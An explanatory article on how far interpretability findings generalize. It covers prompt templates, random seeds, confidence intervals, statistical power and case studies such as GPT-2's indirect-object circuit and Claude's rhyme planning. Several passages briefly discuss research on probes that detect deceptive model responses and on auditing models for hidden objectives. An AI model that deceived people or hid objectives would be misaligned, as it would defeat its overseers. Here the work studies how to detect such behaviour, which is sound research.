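# Small prompt sets, single models and random seeds: how far interpretability findings generalize

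## What is an interpretability finding, and what has been sampled?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Engineers choose how to train a network but don't write the procedure it learns, so researchers have to work out that procedure by experiment. Every such experiment uses particular inputs and a particular network. Researchers often state their findings more broadly, and how far the evidence supports these broader claims depends on which inputs and networks they sampled.

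One well-known finding concerns GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, small components that move information from one word to another. In this account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

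Wang and colleagues tested this on sentences generated from 15 prompt templates, which are sentence frames with slots, here for two names and usually a place and an object. They filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words. The names alone allow 9,900 ordered pairs per template. The team used 100,000 sentences to measure how well the model does the task, 500 for one check on what certain heads copy, and somewhat more than 200 pairs of sentences for the main causal experiments. Some of the templates are nearly identical. Three differ only in their opening words ("Then", "After the lunch", "Afterwards"), two others only in whether the last clause repeats the object's name or uses "it", and another two only in punctuation and an "and". Counting each of these groups once leaves 11 templates. Apart from a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium,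 the team ran every sentence through one model with one set of weights.

### The basic concepts

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a long vector of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that researchers can split this total into the contributions of single components because it is a sum.

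A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template that had three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers looking for a circuit define the behaviour by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The choice of prompts therefore helps define what the circuit explains.

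Activation patching, the usual way to find out which components matter, means replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and records how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across the network shows where the model handles the landmark. If the first prompt had been the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the same procedure would have shown where the model handles language instead. A patching result therefore concerns the difference between two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda hold that it supports no statement about behaviour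 outside the distribution of prompts the researcher used.

Two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, must be trained. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. A probe that works shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which typically has several times as many directions as the activation has entries. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature (or a latent, in some papers), and researchers usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

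Training an SAE or a language model involves random choices, such as the starting weights. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Changing only the seed produces a network with different weights.

### The levels of sampling

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. Take a component e, say one attention head, together with a clean prompt x and an altered prompt x′. Let Mₑ(x) be the output that the component normally has on x, and let Y(x, m) be the model's score on the task when it runs on x while the researcher holds the component's output at m. The effect of the component for this pair of prompts is

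S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

the score with the patch minus the score without it. For a single pair a researcher can compute this exactly. A circuit, though, is supposed to describe the behaviour in general, and the quantity that matters for that is μₑ, the average of S over all the pairs of prompts that count as instances of the behaviour. Nobody can run them all. The researcher averages over a finite dataset and then applies some rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which components belong in the circuit.

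Like the prompts, the model is a sample, because the same training recipe could have produced many different models. The same is true of any SAE or probe that the study uses.

A hypothetical study shows how the levels combine. A team wants to know whether a particular model has a feature for negation. They write 5 templates and fill in the slots to make 1,000 sentences, half of them negated. They then run the sentences through the model and analyze the activations with one SAE. One feature is active on nearly all the negated sentences and almost none of the others. One team member reads the texts that activate it most strongly and labels it "negation".

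| Level | Number in the study | What one more would vary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | The words in the slots |
| Templates | 5 | The sentence structure and the fixed words |
| Datasets | 1 | The author, subject and style of the sentences |
| Training runs of the SAE | 1 | The dictionary of features, for the same model |
| Training runs of the model | 1 | The model's weights, for the same design and data |
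| Model families | 1 | The design, the training data and the developer |
| Auditors | 1 | The person or program that labels the feature |

Suppose a paper tests whether a feature represents negation, using 1,000 sentences generated from five templates that all negate with the word "not". The abstract would probably mention the 1,000 sentences, but they can't be used to distinguish a feature for negation from one for the word "not". Adding a sixth template that uses "never" might make that possible, while generating a million sentences from the same five would not.

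Psychologists encountered this problem with pictures and word lists. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of images into two groups by an irrelevant property and compare people's reaction times to each group. If the analysis treats only the participants as a random sample, almost every laboratory with enough participants will report a significant difference. This happens because the two groups of images will differ slightly by chance, and adding participants makes the estimate of that difference more precise. Treating the images as a random sample too corrects the problem.

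The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called the general mistake pseudoreplication. One form of it is pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this concept to AI evaluation. When the aim is to rank models, it treats each model as one unit, so a panel of 11 models counts as 11 units however many questions each one answers.

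Some papers report both the number of data points and the number of groups they fall into. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests reporting the number of clusters, or groups of related questions, alongside the number of questions. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, has 2,500 questions but only 250 clusters, because it repeats the same problems in many languages. In interpretability, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a table listing the unit of inference for each measurement. One entry has 670 rows of data but only 52 units, because outputs from the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. Researchers can calculate how much this dependence widens a confidence interval or lowers the chance of detecting a real effect.

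Retraining an SAE is easy to confuse with retraining the language model it is applied to. A new SAE seed gives a second measurement of the same model, so any change in the features comes from the SAE's training. Retraining the language model gives a new model to study, but few teams can afford this for large models. More training data does not increase the number of runs sampled at either level, so an SAE fitted to a billion activations still counts as one run.

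Auditors are the level of sampling that studies are most likely to leave uncounted. An auditor decides what a feature stands for or whether a model hides something, and another auditor might decide differently. Programs increasingly do this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a shift, as models have grown, towards automated methods that propose what a feature means, and it gives the task to AI agents. An agent can label thousands of features, but any blind spot it has may affect all of those labels. For a claim about what auditors in general would find, one agent counts as a single auditor, however many features it labels.

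### The population of interest

The population of interest is the full set of cases that a researcher wants a claim to cover. For the indirect-object circuit, it could be the sentences that the 15 templates can generate, all English sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something, or any text in which the model has to avoid a repeated name. It could also include other models.

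Wang and colleagues drew a random sample only for the narrowest of these, where a computer filled the slots. Miller treats hand-picked test questions as if they were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. This is close to literally true for slot fillings, but it is an assumption for templates that a few people thought up, and the near-duplicates among the 15 templates show one way it can fail.

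A representative sample is even harder to get for models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such instances would be. There is no good answer at present, because laboratories trained the available models for scientific or commercial reasons and, with few exceptions, did not aim to cover the range of possible models. Convenience narrows the choice further. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task again because the answer is a single token and easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. These reasons are sensible, but they also mean that a growing literature can rest on a single training run.

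Whether this matters depends on the aim of the research. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release has a hidden objective is studying a population of one model, so a second seed is irrelevant. Its prompts are still a sample, because users will send text that no auditor tried. A researcher who writes "language models do this" is making a claim about a population of models. Trott thinks interpretability research is mostly nomothetic. Wang and colleagues describe their own work similarly, comparing GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology and saying they expect the phenomena they describe to appear more broadly.

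A finding about particular heads has to be reworded before it can apply to another model because, as Trott points out, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. "These 26 heads" doesn't identify anything in another model, but a statement such as "some heads copy the name that occurs only once" might generalize.

### Existence, prevalence and universal claims

An existence claim is a claim that something happens at least once, in at least one model. A prevalence claim is about how often it happens in a stated population of prompts or models. A universal claim is a claim that it happens for every prompt or model in that population.

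Existence, universal and prevalence claims need different evidence. One sound case establishes an existence claim, though checking that it is sound can take a lot of work. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but favourable cases can prove it only if they cover the whole population or come with a separate argument. A prevalence claim needs a sample that resembles the population and has enough independent cases at the level in question. The invented study supports the existence claim that some SAE of some model has a feature that is active on sentences with "not". It used only five templates, which is little evidence for the prevalence claim that the feature is active on most negated English sentences, and only one model, which cannot establish the universal claim that every language model has a negation feature.

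Despite its name, the field's "universality hypothesis" is usually closer to a claim about prevalence. In Barez and colleagues' version, separately trained models *tend* to arrive at similar representations or algorithms, to a degree that depends on their size, design and data.

Averages belong to none of the three kinds. Patching one head might change the score by 1 on every prompt, while patching another changes it by 2 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the rest. The mean effect, μₑ, would be the same for both. To measure how often a component matters, Barez and colleagues propose counting the share of prompts on which the size of the effect reaches a chosen threshold. This share is a prevalence, and it can't be determined from the mean effect alone.

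Writing "the circuit" instead of "a circuit" can also enlarge a claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists this step from existence to uniqueness among the common gaps between what interpretability papers imply and what their evidence covers. An experiment may show that a certain circuit produces a behaviour, but calling it *the* circuit implies that no other circuit in the same model does, which the experiment did not examine. The paper also lists the step from the tested prompts to a general mechanism. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state, before choosing a method, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For the indirect-object circuit, that means naming the sentences over which the effect is averaged, the set of weights, and what replaced the components that the experimenters switched off.

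## How much can a few dozen prompts show?

Suppose a researcher disables everything outside a proposed circuit and runs the model on 30 prompts, and the model answers 27 of them correctly. She wants to know how often the circuit would work across the population of prompts she is interested in. As a best case, assume the 30 prompts are independent random draws from that population.

### Confidence intervals

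If she repeated the test with fresh sets of 30 prompts, the success rate would vary from set to set. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an observed rate p̂ on n prompts, the usual estimate is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/30) ≈ 0.055.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Here the formula gives 79% to 101%, but a proportion cannot exceed 100%.

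The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It keeps every possible true rate p for which the observed 90% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 27 successes in 30 prompts, this formula gives a range of about 74% to 97%. The result is therefore compatible with a circuit that fails on a quarter of prompts or on only 3%. The same formula applies to samples of other things, such as audit teams, where three successes in four would give a range of 30% to 95%.

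The textbook method fails when every prompt succeeds, because the estimated standard error is zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 30 prompts without a failure is (1 − f)³⁰, which is about 4% when f is 10%. A clean run would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were much above 10%, but lower rates remain plausible. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. To bring it under 1%, a researcher would need about 300 prompts without a failure.

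Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often different kinds of interval contained the known true accuracy. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well at every size. Miller recommends the textbook method, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but interpretability studies with a few dozen prompts are too small for it to be reliable.

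The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the data, which helps when a statistic has no convenient formula, such as the overlap between two circuits. A researcher with 30 results draws 30 times from them at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She recomputes the statistic, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. The method cannot make up for a small sample, though. With 27 successes in 30, it gives an interval of roughly 77% to 100%. With 30 in 30, the interval has no width, because there are no failures to resample. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow in small samples generally, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

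Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the standard approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

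where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positives both outrank one negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one positive outranks two random negatives. With A = 0.8 and 25 examples of each kind, the standard error is about 0.063, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. The 25 × 25 = 625 comparisons reuse the same 50 examples. Someone who treated them as independent would get 0.016, a quarter of the right figure.

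Samples of this size occur in practice. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained dozens of probes to detect deception and chose the best all-round one by its scores on 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.8, the average over the three sets would have a standard error of about 0.037. The chosen probe went on to beat the baseline by 0.032. Because the team measured this gain on separate data, noise in the selection did not inflate it. It may well have led them to pass over a better probe. (All the probes faced the same examples, which makes the comparison between them less noisy than these figures suggest.)

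### Power, and why weak studies exaggerate

Many interpretability findings are comparisons. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% normally and 70% when a researcher disables one attention head, and she tests each condition on a separate set of 30 prompts. By convention, the difference she observes is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the true rates were equal. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size.

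The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/30 + 0.7 × 0.3/30) = 0.10, so the observed difference has to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant. The true difference is also 20 points, so the observed one will fall short about half the time, giving the experiment a power of about one half. If she finds no significant difference, she has learned little about whether the head matters.

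Researchers often aim for 80% power. The number of prompts this takes in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% power. For 90% against 70% the answer is about 60. For 90% against 80% it is about 200. In general, the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Miller works through a case in which two models differ by 3 points on the same questions, and under plausible assumptions about 969 questions are necessary.

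When no formula fits, a researcher can estimate power by simulation, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. She generates thousands of fake datasets with the effect she expects, runs her intended test on each, and counts how many results are significant. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, and a test with 25 people detects it about 30% of the time.

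Card and colleagues also examined published work in language processing. The WNLI test set in the widely used GLUE benchmark had 147 examples, so a new model would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 1.7 points on WNLI. Of the studies with human raters that they collected from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer.

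Low power also distorts the effects researchers find. In the example with the disabled head, only observed differences of 20 points or more are significant. If many teams ran this experiment and published only their significant results, the published differences would average about 28 points, 1.4 times the true difference. If the true difference were 10 points, a team would still need to observe about 18 for significance, and the significant results would average about 23. Card and colleagues describe a similar case with a larger sample, where the true improvement is 2 points on a test of 500 examples and the two models agree on 90% of them. The power is about 25%, and a typical significant result is 1.9 times the true improvement. With 2,000 examples, the power rises to nearly 80% and the ratio falls to 1.1. In very weak studies, a fair share of the significant results point in the wrong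 direction.

Selection for luck can also happen without journals, as when a researcher measures all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 30 prompts and reports the largest effects. If none of the heads mattered, a 5% threshold would still flag about seven of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies standard corrections for this across all the comparisons a researcher makes, including those she might not have reported. A correction reduces false positives but leaves the surviving effects too large, so it is sensible to measure them again on new prompts. Some of the bigger gain of 0.108 that Natarajan and colleagues obtained is probably luck too, because they picked the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing its results there. They describe this figure as a ceiling.

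Some false findings remain after any correction of this kind. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 film reviews through an untrained language model with random weights. Several summary directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A random network still preserves some information about its input words, so a larger sample would probably make such a result more statistically significant. The paper instead proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network does better.

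### Prompts that share a template

So far we have assumed that the prompts are independent. Prompts from one template usually aren't, because they share their sentence structure and most of their words. If the model does well on one of them, it will probably do well on the others too.

Psychologists had the same problem with pictures and word lists. Herbert H. Clark named it in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the first title, though any researcher would prefer the second.

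Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests which ignore one source of variation, such as differences between the items, can produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 simple shapes. Under the standard analysis, the difference between faces and shapes in the response of the amygdala, a region associated with emotion, was 26 times its uncertainty. When they treated the pictures as a sample too, this fell to 2.8. A smaller difference between angry and fearful faces, with ten pictures of each, fell from 3.3 to 0.7 and was no longer distinguishable from noise. They add that a significant result may be impossible with very few pictures, however many people take part. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) makes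 the same criticism of psychologists who generalize over tasks and research sites without treating them as samples.

For prompts, the design effect gives the size of the problem. Let m be the number of prompts per template, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If each result has variance σ², the average over one template has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

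The factor in brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is 0, and m when ρ is 1, in which case all the prompts from a template together provide only as much information as one prompt. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information as the full set of prompts.

If 100 prompts come from 5 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between results from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 10. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is then nearly 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the prompts were independent.

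| Prompts | Templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | about 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | about 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

With a fixed number of templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. Writing new templates takes more work than filling slots, but after the first few prompts per template, only new templates increase the effective sample size much.

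A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, but the value varies a lot between datasets, so researchers have to estimate it from their own data. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions, using real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was about three times the unadjusted one. That implies a design effect of about 9 and, if the passages had equal numbers of questions, a ρ of about 0.54. The same calculation gives about 0.28 on the multilingual test MGSM and about 0.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

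Five templates are too few to do this well. Miller's adjustment for clusters also relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives overly narrow intervals when data are scarce. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave correct intervals at every size they tried. A researcher who prefers the bootstrap has to resample whole templates, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. But five templates allow only 126 different resamples.

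The design effect matters only if a claim extends beyond the five templates to others, for which the model might even use different heads. If the claim covers only sentences that the five templates can generate, the effective sample size is the full 100 prompts.

The problem extends beyond templates. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that variation from the wording of the instructions, or from the model that grades the answers, does not shrink as the number of test items grows. Naive confidence intervals do shrink, so they contain the true value less often as the dataset grows. In two of Messing's applications, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

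It is hard to guess which source of variation will dominate. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt on its own for under 0.5%. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of training instructions, a pair with one asking for honesty and the other for deception, explained 71% of the variation in performance. A study that trains its probe on only one such pair has a sample of one for the factor that explained most of the variation. Messing suggests running a small pilot study that varies everything at once, to find out where the variation lies before spending the rest of the budget.

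### Pairing

The experiment with the disabled head used separate prompts for the two conditions. It would be better to run every prompt both ways and analyse the difference for each one. Some prompts are harder than others, and this shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. For scores A and B on the same prompts,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The last term is absent when the prompts differ. If the model tends to find the same prompts hard in both conditions, the covariance is positive and the noise falls. (A negative covariance would increase it, but this is unusual.)

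Suppose the model answers 27 of 30 prompts correctly, and with the head disabled it answers 21 of those 27 correctly and still gets the other three wrong. Disabling the head then makes six correct answers wrong and corrects none. If the head made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of all six changing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Ignoring the pairing would give a p-value just over 5%, which misses the threshold for significance. In this favourable case, where all the changes go one way, about 40 prompts, each run twice, give 80% power, whereas the unpaired design needed 60 in each group.

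*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to a given question. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, suppose two models each solve about half. If a researcher treats their results as separate samples, with one answer per question, the scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, as does averaging over many answers to each question. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

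Interpretability researchers often have both advantages already. Activation patching compares runs of the same prompt with and without the patch, and researchers can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which removes the noise from sampling answers. The patch's effect still varies from prompt to prompt, and repeated runs of the same prompt cannot reduce that variation.

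Pairing also reduces Clark's problem. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a reply by Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues, who objected that experimenters rarely pick their items at random. Matching the items carefully across conditions removes most of the bias. In a study of negation, this means writing a negated and a plain version of each sentence from the same template, so that the template's peculiarities affect both. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between the differences, which is often lower, though it isn't zero if negation works differently in different templates.

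### When a few prompts are enough

The sample sizes above are for moderate effects, but some interventions in neural networks have effects so large and regular that they need far fewer prompts. If a patch raises the rate of a certain answer from 5% to 95%, five prompts per condition are enough to detect the change about nine times in ten. If it changes the answer on every one of ten independent prompts, chance is not a credible explanation. Requiring hundreds of prompts would waste effort here, and a claim that an effect exists doesn't need them.

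The same ten prompts are much weaker evidence of how often the patch works. The 95% Wilson interval for ten successes in ten starts at 72%, so we can conclude that the patch can change the answer, but not that it almost always does.

There is no sampling error if the researcher tests the whole population. Westfall and colleagues make this exception for a study that uses every single-digit number. A toy network that adds two digits has 100 possible inputs, so a researcher who runs them all needs no confidence interval for that network's average behaviour.

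This is out of reach for natural language, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't bring it closer. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, so the sampling error is negligible for a claim about those templates. For a claim about English sentences with an indirect object, a ρ of 0.5 would limit the effective sample size to 30, or to 22 if near-duplicate templates are counted once. Even these figures treat the hand-written templates as a random sample.

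## What does one carefully studied prompt prove?

Researchers may spend hours on a single prompt, tracing how the model gets from the input to one output word. One such case study can be enough to show that something happens at least once, or to refute a claim about every case. For instance, if researchers showed that in just one poem a model chose its rhyme before writing the line, they would refute the view that language models always improvise their rhymes.

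We could learn almost nothing from the poem about how often models plan. Even if a researcher had picked it at random, the 95% Wilson interval for one success in one trial runs from 21% to 100%, and researchers rarely choose case studies at random.

### How researchers trace a single prompt

The best-known case studies come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital.

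To find out, the team built an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading to one output. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It is a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. For each prompt, the team replaced the MLPs with these features and copied the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, from the real model. The features never reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the team added "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference.

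The active features become the nodes of the graph. Holding the attention patterns fixed lets researchers calculate how much each feature directly adds to another, and these contributions become the edges. They then remove nodes and edges that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand, under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The error nodes and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt, so each graph describes only one prompt.

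The Dallas graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to produce "Austin". It also has a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". The graph describes the substitute network, so the team ran tests on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a two-step route exists and affects the answer to this prompt, though the shortcut means it isn't the only route.

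In another case, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second line, though they had expected it to improvise. When they suppressed the rabbit features there, Claude wrote a differently structured line ending in "habit". At each token position in turn, they also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", and this affected the final word only at the newline. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that this comparison of positions used one poem.

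In a further test on a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how often the injection works. The only evidence they report on how often Claude plans without interference is that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

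### The prompts that gave no insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples "existence proofs" and "a biased sample", and say they suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. This wording fits the evidence, but their introduction is bolder in places. For example, they state that Claude "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally, but a selection of successes can't show how often this happens.

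Suppose a team tries 100 prompts, understands 25 of them, and finds two-step reasoning in 20 of those 25. The true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 75 prompts involve two-step reasoning, to 95%, if all of them do. Trying more prompts would not narrow this range unless the method also succeeded on a larger share of them. Reporting a rate of 80% would assume that the prompts the team understood resemble the rest, which seems unlikely because simple mechanisms are probably easier to find.

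For the same reason, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this should only very modestly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous.

Selecting cases weakens existence claims less, provided that the final test is independent of the selection. Anyone who looks through a thousand graphs will find a few that look meaningful by chance. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run follow-up tests only after choosing a case. A chance pattern in a graph would be unlikely to predict what happens when someone changes the real model. This protection would weaken if a team tried many interventions and published only the ones that worked.

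In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in full how they chose their examples. They built graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and used a language model to pick the ten most interesting. They read those ten and judged two worth presenting. In one, the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" led to "Fork", and features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model's likely continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Without the figure of 1,000, a reader might take such a graph as typical. Two in 1,000 isn't the rate of planning, though, because nobody examined the other 990 graphs by hand.

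### From one prompt to many

Researchers have relied on small numbers of graphs partly because annotating one by hand can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues had a language model group the features instead, at about 5 cents per heavily pruned graph. They then wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of the questions. It missed features that were present in two of the other three. Suppressing the group generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

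This is a prevalence result, and it suggests that the Dallas case was typical of its kind, at least in Gemma. But all 100 questions ask for the capital of a place identified by something within it, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of two-step reasoning.

For rhyme, the larger studies disagree more. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. They generated 1,050 first lines in 10 rhyme families and tested 23 open models. Using a simpler method than transcoders, they altered the activation at the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. In most of the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it had ended in the original rhyme without the change.

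Planning should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. To test this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of each poem, then had the model fill in the final word again. All 23 models gave a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is "universal" in models with at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but they tested only these 23. The effect in each model is an average over poems, so a model could show it while planning in only a minority of them.

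Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested 985 first lines on five Qwen-3 models and traced up to 100 successful rhymes in each. In the larger models, they could also change the rhyme in advance, getting the intended sound about 40% of the time. But the words the model wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. In the typical graph, the model starts the second line with little planning, then retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line when it nears the end of the second.

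Jacopin re-examined the newline in four small open models. He first injected a rhyme word there and let the model write the whole next line. In one Gemma setup, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the injection did not produce the rhyme at the end. In another experiment, he replaced Gemma's entire activation at the newline, at every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

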